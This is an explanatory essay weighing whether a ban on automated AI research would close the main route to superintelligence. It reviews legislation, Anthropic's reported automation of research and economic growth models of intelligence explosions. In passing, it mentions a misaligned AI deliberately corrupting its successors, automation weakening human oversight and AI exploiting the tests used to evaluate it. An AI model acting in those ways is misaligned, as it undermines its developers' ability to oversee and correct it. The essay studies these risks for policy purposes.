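# Whether banning automated AI research would close the main route to superintelligence

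## What the ban would forbid and what it would have to achieve

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. Several 2026 proposals would stop those systems from taking over the research. Supporters argue that the feedback loop of AI building better AI is the fastest and least controllable way to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Critics reply that human researchers could get there without the loop, given more chips, better hardware and better algorithms. One proposal, US congressman Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026).

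AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in what AI can do (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, leaves open whether AI improving AI matters much for that step, because nobody understands the dynamics well. An interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describes a field divided on whether such explosions are possible, even though many decision makers already treat AI self-improvement as a red line.

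### How companies make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a huge collection of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The numbers start out random, so the first outputs are noise. In training, a computer feeds the network examples, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Training compute is the number of operations this takes. It depends on how many chips a company uses, how fast they are and how long they run. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that a training run for a leading model takes around three months.

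Training an AI system takes algorithms and data as well as chips. The algorithms are the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its numbers, and the later rounds of training that turn a text predictor into something useful. The data includes text and code that people wrote and, increasingly, exercises that AI systems generate to train later systems.

Better recipes reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and this reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. Researchers often combine it with the growth in chips into a single figure, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A company with ten times the compute and a recipe ten times as efficient has a hundred times the effective compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute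 has produced one jump in ability as large as that from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Finding a better recipe is mostly trial and error. A researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if it saw its training material in a different order. Someone then writes the code, trains a small model each way, and works out whether any difference is real and would hold at full size. Each cycle of idea, code, experiment and interpretation uses experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas before a large training run. A fixed supply of chips therefore limits the speed of research however many researchers there are. This limit is called the compute bottleneck, and it makes research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results, valuable.

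### Where AI can take over from people

In July 2025, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automating AI research. In its report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), Toner, Beers and colleagues arranged the tasks in four levels. The lowest is software and hardware engineering, followed by running experiments, then designing them, and finally strategy, which means setting directions and deciding what deserves resources. They expect the higher levels to be harder to automate and to yield little data on progress until shortly before full automation.

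*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, offers a finer measure. It splits the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, the AI assists and a human reviews everything. At 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves. The ratings are subjective, and Epoch AI's researchers admit that future AI systems might make progress in a way that resembles no current job, which the list would miss.

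Anthropic has published the most detail about its own position on the ladder. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that by May 2026 the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. They also described a test of running experiments towards a fixed goal, in which Claude must make a small training program run faster. Claude managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer version managed about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

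Favaro and Clark's evidence on taste was more mixed. They took 129 moments at which an Anthropic researcher had gone off on a detour and asked various Claude models what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% about five months earlier. But they had chosen these moments because the human had room to improve. Where the human's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark still counted taste as a human advantage "for now".

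Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic was saying that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development under human supervision. That description is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, not level 5.

### What falls under the ban

The ban would forbid automated AI research, in which AI systems choose, run and interpret the experiments that produce better AI and people do little of the work. In human-led research, people choose the directions and experiments, whether or not they use AI as a tool. An engineer who chooses an experiment and has Claude write all the code for it is doing human-led research.

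It is hard to classify research in which people set the direction and AI picks the experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week, though the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People did so little of the work that the project is closer to automated research, but a company could truthfully describe it as research under human direction. Anthropic expected its own future to look something like this, with AI development substantially automated while people set directions and judge results, so it matters a good deal whether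 a ban would cover such projects.

"Recursive self-improvement", the phrase in Khanna's bill, makes matters worse, because people use it for nearly everything on the ladder. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it to cases ranging from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including loops that quickly fizzle out. By that definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when programmers first used one model to write code for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves "autonomous" recursive self-improvement for systems that do much of the work with limited human direction, and says that anyone using the idea should specify how much people are involved and where. That seems right, because a ban based on Ord's definition would outlaw ordinary programming at every AI company.

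A ban alone means a ban on automated AI research with no limit on computing power or human-led research. Companies could keep buying chips, hiring researchers and giving those researchers AI tools. Khanna's bill also includes other measures, such as licences for training and rules for chips. But the claim about the main route concerns the ban on automated research, so testing it means asking what that ban would do by itself.

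### Good's argument and the three loops

The idea that the loop leads to superintelligence goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would follow. Ord points out that the argument relies on repetition, with one system building a second that is better at building systems and so builds a third.

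Good's argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman at everything, so it describes what happens after superintelligence, or something close to it, exists. Supporters of a ban need a different claim, that AI roughly as good as human AI researchers (or good enough to replace most of them) can start the loop and continue it until it produces superintelligence. Good also leaves open how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to make. If each generation brings a smaller gain for more effort, the loop can continue without producing much improvement. *From AGI to ASI* raises two ways this could happen: methods of evaluation may fail to keep up with what they have to evaluate, or the resources needed to continue the loop may grow sharply.

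There is also more than one loop. Davidson and colleagues distinguish feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. In the first, better software makes better AI, which writes better software. In the second, AI designs better chips and then runs on them. In the third, robots build chip factories, and the additional chips can run more AI to design better robots.

| Feedback loop | Main delay in each round | Room to grow before physical limits, in effective compute |
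|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a new model | About 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months, to refit factories and make a new stock of chips | About 6 more |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | About 5 more, and another 9 with solar energy captured in space |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first because it is entirely virtual, AI companies can generate the training data from their own work, and results come back quickly. By contrast, chip design depends on craft knowledge that specialists outside the AI companies pass from master to apprentice, and its experiments happen in the physical world. Automating factories requires good robots. If the software loop were strong enough by itself, it would cause a software-only intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates rapidly through better algorithms and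 data while the stock of chips stays fixed.

They put the chance that the software loop would sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%. With chip technology added, the figure is about 75%, and with all three loops about 90%, leaving aside regulation and conflict. These judgements rest on thin data about returns to research, but they matter for a ban because a law aimed at research inside AI companies would catch the software loop, the quickest, and could miss AI that designs chips for a semiconductor firm. Toner and colleagues count hardware design as AI research and development when it improves AI, but a legislator could easily leave it out.

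### What makes a route the main one

The main route is the one that would reach superintelligence first if nothing changed, but it may be only slightly faster than the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated research would take four years. Banning it would delay superintelligence by two years if human-led research would take six, and by thirty-six years if human-led research would take forty. Automated research is the main route in both cases, so supporters and critics can agree on which route is fastest and still disagree about whether the ban is worth having.

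They also disagree about which route is ahead. Toner and colleagues found that participants in their workshop pictured automation differently. In one picture, AI takes over a growing share of research, raising its pace by perhaps 20% at first, then tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond, while human involvement falls towards zero. If so, the automated route is probably far ahead. In another, AI takes over the research but progress levels off because each unit of effort yields too little. A third applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up part of a process helps only until the slow parts dominate. The work that AI cannot do, and people must, then limits the pace. Or progress may keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do. AI research could then move very fast with humans still at the center of it, and a ban alone would leave most of that speed untouched.

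More data may not settle this in advance, because people who expect an explosion can see each remaining weakness of AI as the next thing to fix, while sceptics can see each newly automated task as one of the easy ones.

### Three meanings of "closing" the route

The most ambitious thing a ban could achieve is that superintelligence never arrives. For a ban alone to do that, every other route would have to be a dead end, permanently, however many chips people buy and however clever their tools become. Slowness would not be enough. Anyone who wants this result has a more direct instrument, which is to prohibit the thing itself. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose that nobody may develop or deploy a superintelligent system, by whatever method. (Their definition sets a lower bar than the usual one: it includes systems that match human performance across a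 broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.)

A ban could instead greatly delay superintelligence. Khanna's bill appears to aim at something like this, since its prohibition lasts only until safeguards exist and the agency consents. How long the delay must be depends on what people need the time for. Anthropic has said that slowing down would probably be good if it could be done effectively, and that past arms-control regimes took decades to build. Two years is short by that standard, though it could be long for a team with a specific safety problem to solve. Anthropic also warns that a slowdown may simply let the least cautious developers catch up.

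Finally, a ban might lead to superintelligence arriving by a process that people can oversee better, though perhaps at nearly the same date. Toner and colleagues give two reasons to expect automation to weaken oversight: the research would produce fewer outputs that people can follow, and people would have less time to examine them. Ord adds that a single misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Keeping people in charge of the experiments might prevent some of this, but it would not guarantee that they understand the results. At Anthropic, human review of code had already become a bottleneck by mid-2026, while people were still directing the research, and the company had put an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change. In the company's retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs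 behind past incidents on its website, so taking AI out of the process can also remove some oversight.

Evidence can favor one of these outcomes and count against another. If human-led research would reach superintelligence two years later than automated research, a ban alone would only delay it modestly, but may still be worth having for oversight. If the gap is thirty years and the ban drives automated research into hidden data centers, the ban would slow public research but make the dangerous automated research harder to detect. Estimates of how fast research can go are mostly useful for predicting the delay, and are little help in judging whether anyone would understand the resulting system.

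## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Predicting how long a ban would delay superintelligence requires comparing how fast software improves with and without the feedback loop. Economic models treat better AI as a larger research workforce, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the loop the same way. Most of these models include both this feedback and the opposing effect of improvements becoming harder to find, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general.

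### Progress with human researchers

Applied to AI software, Jones's equation is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, so if A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much of the same work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. L is the amount of research labor, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work and have to coordinate. Doubling their number therefore multiplies progress by 2^λ, which is usually less than two. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) is positive and sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, an effect economists call "fishing out".

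Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of the software, δ L^λ / A^β. If the team stays the same size, each doubling of A divides this rate by 2^β, so growth slows. The rate stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, L^λ grows at λn, while A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. These are equal when software grows at λn/β, and its growth settles at that rate over time.

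With illustrative values of λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and 40% annual growth in the number of researchers, n is about 0.34 and software grows at a rate of about 0.40, doubling every 1.7 years. Real companies have recently hired much faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts the growth in their research staff at about 2.4-fold a year, which would make software double every eight months. But no company can sustain that rate of hiring for long. If the workforce stopped growing, software growth would stop being exponential, and with β = 0.5 efficiency would eventually rise only with the square of time.

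### Progress with AI researchers

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. The amount of labor is the number of chips times the efficiency of the software running on them, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up ideas, which divides the rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

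This condition doesn't determine how fast research goes when AI takes over. If AI then supplies a hundred times as much labor as the human team did, research immediately goes about 16 times as fast (100^0.6 ≈ 16), and the doubling time drops from 1.7 years to about 40 days. After this one-time jump, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5, each takes about 7% less time, so progress accelerates. With β = 0.7, each takes about 7% longer, so the explosion gradually slows.

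The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take in these illustrative cases.

| Who does the research | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| People, increasing by 40% a year | 17 years | 24 years |
| AI, starting with a hundred times the labor | 9 months | 2.2 years |

Even the loop that slows down is more than twenty years ahead of the human researchers. So whether λ exceeds β gets most of the attention, but it does not settle whether a ban would cause a long delay. The size of the jump matters at least as much, and a compute bottleneck could make it far smaller than sixteenfold.

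The jump sets the initial pace of progress, and the feedback keeps that pace from falling sharply as ideas get harder to find. If the AI workforce stayed at a hundred times the human one instead of growing as the software improved, ten doublings with β = 0.5 would take nearly ten years.

### What a ban changes in the equation

A ban removes the link L = CA, so L again consists of human researchers. Efficiency still grows exponentially, at a rate of λn/β, for as long as the number of researchers keeps growing. If superintelligence needed a thousandfold gain in efficiency, the human team in the example would achieve it in 17 years. In this model the ban delays superintelligence, and only an obstacle outside the model could make the delay permanent.

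The simple equation also leaves out the AI tools that researchers would keep. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can, and the human ones limit the total, as in Amdahl's law. Even with unlimited AI labor, research capacity cannot exceed

L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the human workforce, α is the share of the work that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. With that value, a law that reserved half of the work for people would still let research capacity rise up to sixfold, and a law that reserved a fifth would let it rise up to 62-fold. This is awkward for anyone drafting a ban, because choosing experiments and interpreting them may take up only a small part of the working week. The gain would come only once, though. With the human share fixed by law, growth would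 eventually return to λn/β.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make better AI. This loop doesn't require AI systems to do any research, so a ban on automated AI research alone would leave it in place. In the paper's equations, the loop could in principle sustain an acceleration by itself, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software one.

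### Estimating the returns to research

Nobody can yet observe AI running the whole loop, but there are records of how much software improved as human research expanded. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use these records in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought. They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. In Jones's equation, r is λ/β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

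Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling of AI efficiency needs more than twice as much research as the last. In a toy example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, after which the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second needs three papers and takes 1.5 months, and each later one is shorter still. If this pattern continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months.

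The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI's researchers estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best solution under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson add a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Algorithms' efficiency rose about 28% a year while the number of programmers rose about 7%, which suggests an r of 4, though they advise treating this estimate with great caution.

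These figures mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they omit new abilities entirely. Eth and Davidson think that including each could raise the figures by up to a factor of two, and their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because the researchers in the historical data had more computing power every year and AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not. This range runs from a clear fizzle to a strong explosion, so we cannot tell from the historical record alone which to expect.

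Software progress could be fast even if it was slowing down. If software were doubling every month when AI took over AI research and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve roughly thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson compare this, very loosely, with a year of recent progress from all sources, including new chips. The improvement would start from AI that could already do the work of AI researchers.

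Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it operates now, with people still in it. They score AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and the figure seems to be rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers may misjudge how much faster they work.

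### Simulating the years after automation

Davidson and Tom Houlden took the next step in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start the clock when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with thirty equally capable systems, each thinking thirty times as fast. To Jones's equation they add experiment compute, so that research input is

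R = L^α C^(1−α)

leaving out constants. Here α is the weight of thinking as against experiments (a different use of the letter from Tadepalli's), and their middle value for it is 0.5. Labor still grows with the software, but the chips do not, so each doubling takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. The threshold becomes harder to pass, since λα must now exceed β.

They also give software a ceiling. The returns to research fall steadily as software improves, and reach zero at the limit of what any program could do on those chips. The simulation then draws values at random from these ranges:

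| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, with chips fixed | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of pace per doubling of parallel labor (λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year. In about 20%, it made more than ten years of progress in that time. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, from the model behind the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden expect that such a gain, starting from AI that matches top experts in AI research, would produce systems that are significantly superhuman in many broad domains. That is close to superintelligence, though superintelligence would extend to virtually every task.

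Whether three years of AI progress could fit into one depends mostly on the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent progress came from software and half from chips, so three years of overall progress with chips fixed requires six years of software progress. A steady eightfold speed-up would produce eight years' worth in one year. At the middle values, each doubling is at first only about 3% quicker than the last, and progress starts slowing after a few factors of ten. Fitting ten years into one requires twenty years of software progress, so it needs either an initial speed-up near the top of the range or a long acceleration with the ceiling on software progress far away.

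Their estimate of the jump comes partly from a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. A simple version of the equation gave a 15-fold speedup for software progress. They chose a middle value of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden took more steps to reach their middle value for returns. They started with 1.4, from image recognition, and doubled it because more efficient training also allows more capable models. They then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Next they cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation arrived. Several of these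 steps are guesses, each large enough to move the answer across the threshold by itself. It is reasonable to conclude from the simulation that a severalfold speed-up lasting a year is plausible, and to put much less weight on the exact percentages, as Davidson and Houlden recommend.

The simulation is cautious in assuming a fixed number of chips, since the number would probably keep growing in reality. But it also assumes that nobody in the company pauses to understand a result, check its safety or consult a lawyer, all of which would slow progress.

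### Ord's objection to runaway growth

If the exponent on A in Jones's equation is above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hardly anyone who uses the equation expects this to happen literally. They expect some limit to intervene, and hope that the curve fits well until then. Ord argues that the singularity is misleading, because it comes from two choices in the model that hide other kinds of growth.

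The first choice is to set dA/dt to a power of A. Ord replaces the power with any function, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small increase dA then takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from today's level of A to infinity gives the time until the singularity, if the total is finite. Ord's blow-up condition requires that the total be finite and that f(A) stay above zero throughout, so that growth never stalls.

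With powers of A, everything that grows faster than an exponential meets the condition. The function f(A) = A log A does not, even though it also makes A grow faster than any exponential. A grows as a double exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially, but it would take infinite time to reach infinity, so there is no singularity. Ord thinks something like this could happen if A measured the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the population grew, in proportion to the logarithm of the population. Still, only a narrow set of functions falls between an exponential and a singularity, and Ord would treat them as a footnote if it were not for the second choice.

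That choice is to let improvements feed back instantly. In reality each round of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by that date. With a fixed generation time, even a rule that adds A² each round produces only double-exponential growth.

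A singularity requires rounds of improvement to shorten towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it because they add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their total grows without limit. The improvements, however small, must also add up to more than any fixed level. A loop can therefore reach a singularity even if each round adds less than the last, provided the rounds shorten fast enough, and can fail to reach one even if every round improves AI enormously.

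Ord doubts that the rounds of improvement can shorten indefinitely. Rewriting the software tools around a model might take seconds, but that is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and improvements to the main training run take months. Ord thinks growth would probably be exponential at human speed at first, then faster than exponential as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at machine speed, and eventually level off.

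Eth and Davidson had considered a similar objection and replied that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut the next training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Davidson and Houlden built this into a variant of their simulation, and the results hardly changed. But the variant lets training time halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, with no lower limit, so it does not test the limit Ord has in mind.

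This weakens arguments for a ban that depend on AI going to infinity, or nearly so, within weeks. It weakens the argument from speed much less, since in Ord's own example a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-led progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. It is also a problem for a rule that would start only when someone detects an explosion. Whether growth explodes depends on the whole future path of f(A), so measurements over a few months can provide evidence but cannot settle the question. Measured growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% a month would look like the start of a singularity in the standard model, but it need not be one.

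### Fast progress without amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates speed from feedback more sharply, with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a measures how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if none of the gain were lost. χ (chi) is the fraction that survives testing, integration and training into the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a gain in one cycle leads to a larger gain in the next, while if R is below 1, the effect fades over successive cycles.

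The formula does not include the number of human researchers or chips. In Burtsev's basic model, adding more of either speeds up progress without changing R. Progress could therefore be very fast under an effective ban, and it could look quite ordinary just after R had passed 1. The speed of growth also depends on how long each gain takes to lead to better research. If R were 1.5 and this took half a year, the amplified part could double no faster than about every ten months, however many chips a company had.

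Improvements can also spread between companies. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can have a combined R above 1 even when each has an R below 1 by itself, because a tool from one raises the productivity of the others. A law that tested each company separately could miss this combined effect.

Burtsev also simulates how long it takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then superintelligence. AGI here means broad competence across a chosen set of tasks. Superintelligence means substantially better performance on the same tasks, which is a looser standard than beating the best humans at virtually everything. The rows differ only in the strength of the feedback, a.

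| Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 (R stays below 1) | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5 |

Removing even moderate feedback delays superintelligence by about seventy years in Burtsev's model, but this is weaker support for a ban than it first appears, because the delay comes largely from assuming that human-led research never expands. The row without feedback keeps baseline research productivity constant for a century, whereas under a ban alone, companies would go on adding chips and people. If baseline productivity grew by 10% a year and AGI still arrived after 24 years, Burtsev's equation would put superintelligence at about 38 years instead of 96. Burtsev also chose the levels for AGI and superintelligence as illustrations, and set the 24 years to match surveys of experts.

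The symbol r means different things in these works. Eth and Davidson define it as λ/β, which is 1.2 in the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. Ord uses it for the exponent 1+λ−β, which is 1.1 for the same numbers. Both have a threshold of 1, so they are easy to confuse. Davidson and Houlden define r as λα/β. If experiments carry half the weight in research, α is 0.5 and r falls to 0.6, so progress in the same example slows down instead of accelerating. Burtsev's r is the baseline productivity of research and has no threshold.

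### Efficiency and intelligence

In Jones's equation, better AI means more labor from the same chips. Ord points out that this describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labor, and that nobody has yet modeled an explosion of intelligence. He regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AIs doing research could also work on making their successors smarter, and would presumably choose the better mix of the two. The model is a lower bound only if the AI can already do all of the research, because extra copies would lack any essential skill that the original lacks.

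Tadepalli illustrates this point using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. In Tadepalli's own model, acceleration therefore lasts only if efficiency improves fast enough to keep enlarging the AI workforce and capability improves fast enough to keep shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Each has its own rate of return, and both rates must be above 1.

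The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli bases the capability estimate on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete half the time. Both requirements held in 49% of simulated cases. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurred in none of the simulated cases with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute, either of which could stop a loop that meets both requirements.

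Task length is a questionable stand-in for capability. Ord notes that METR's task-length measure could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, even without creativity or the ability to learn on the job. Whether AI progress is speeding up can also depend on the scale used. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating system but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

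Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the software loop to accelerate. Computers are already better than people at many well-defined optimisation problems, where a program can check each answer, and AI could improve quickly at these while a shortage of data slows its progress elsewhere. Even the narrow acceleration might be brief. If code already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and the parts of the system that AI cannot improve then limit further progress.

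## Arguments that superintelligence needs no AI researcher

In the growth models, human researchers under a ban still improve AI, but more slowly. Critics of a ban also point to routes to superintelligence in which AI does no AI research. The fullest survey of these routes is *From AGI to ASI*, which Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and revised in November. It describes four ways to get from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. A ban on automated AI research targets only recursive improvement.

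They define AGI as a system about as good as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Their bar for superintelligence is higher than usual, because the system must outperform large organisations of experts, not just the best individual. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and an AI that reliably does better in a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. Millions of copies of one system can count as a single superintelligence.

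All four routes start from AGI, so the survey does not settle how long people would take to reach AGI under a ban. Genewein and colleagues also list frictions for each route, and say that nobody yet knows which would slow progress and which would stop it for years.

| Route | What would make AI superhuman | Frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Bigger models, more data, more computing power | Cost; shortages of chips, energy and data; a possible ceiling on the current kind of model; no good test of general ability above the human level |
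| New paradigms | Different designs or ways of learning | Ideas get harder to find; a good one may prove itself only at a scale that takes heavy investment to reach |
| Collectives | Many human-level systems working together | Chips and energy for all the copies; rising costs of coordination |
| Recursive improvement | AI that helps to make better AI | Time and money for experiments, training and hardware; loops that level off or degenerate; tests that AI learns to exploit |

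### More computing power

AI has improved fairly predictably as companies have trained larger models with more data and computing power. Theory also gives a reason to expect this to continue. Learning is a search among possible models of the world, and planning is a search among possible futures, so more computing power allows more search. In the mathematical theory of universal AI, an ideal agent called AIXI does at least as well as any other agent on average over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it. These approximations get better with more computing power, and the theory sets no limit at the human level.

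Search without good guidance takes an impractical amount of computation on almost any real problem. Chess is the standard example. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between the program AlphaZero and Stockfish, a champion chess engine. AlphaZero did not lose a game, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The two programs ran on different hardware, so their compute was not equal. Still, AlphaZero's better sense of where to look made up for examining almost a thousand times fewer positions. Even Stockfish relied on shortcuts that people had spent decades refining.

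Large models learn many of their own shortcuts from data, so more compute can improve both the search and the shortcuts that guide it. But in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord said that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. If error falls as compute to the power −a, then a is only about 0.05. Nobody knows how much ability another halving would bring, so this figure doesn't show that scaling will fail. It does suggest that scaling requires either an enormous budget or researchers who keep finding ways to use compute more efficiently.

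### A new paradigm

According to Genewein and colleagues, researchers broadly agree that the current recipe, training a text predictor and then refining it, is not enough even for AGI. Models still need to learn continually from experience, remember over long periods, and make reliable decisions in changing surroundings. Many people are working on these problems within the existing approach. A paradigm shift would be more drastic, perhaps to a system that learns mainly by trial and error from the start, or to one that runs on hardware modeled on neurons.

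A new AI paradigm could be enough for superintelligence if it removed whatever limit was holding AI back. It might also make AI efficient enough to reach superintelligence on the chips companies already own. People developed the current paradigm without automated researchers, and a ban on automated AI research alone would leave them free to look for the next one.

Forecasters can extend the past growth in compute, but there is no past trend for an idea that nobody has had, so nobody can say when researchers would find it. Research also tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that the number of automated researchers could grow 18-fold in little more than a year. A ban would rule that out, and companies would have to hire and train people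 instead.

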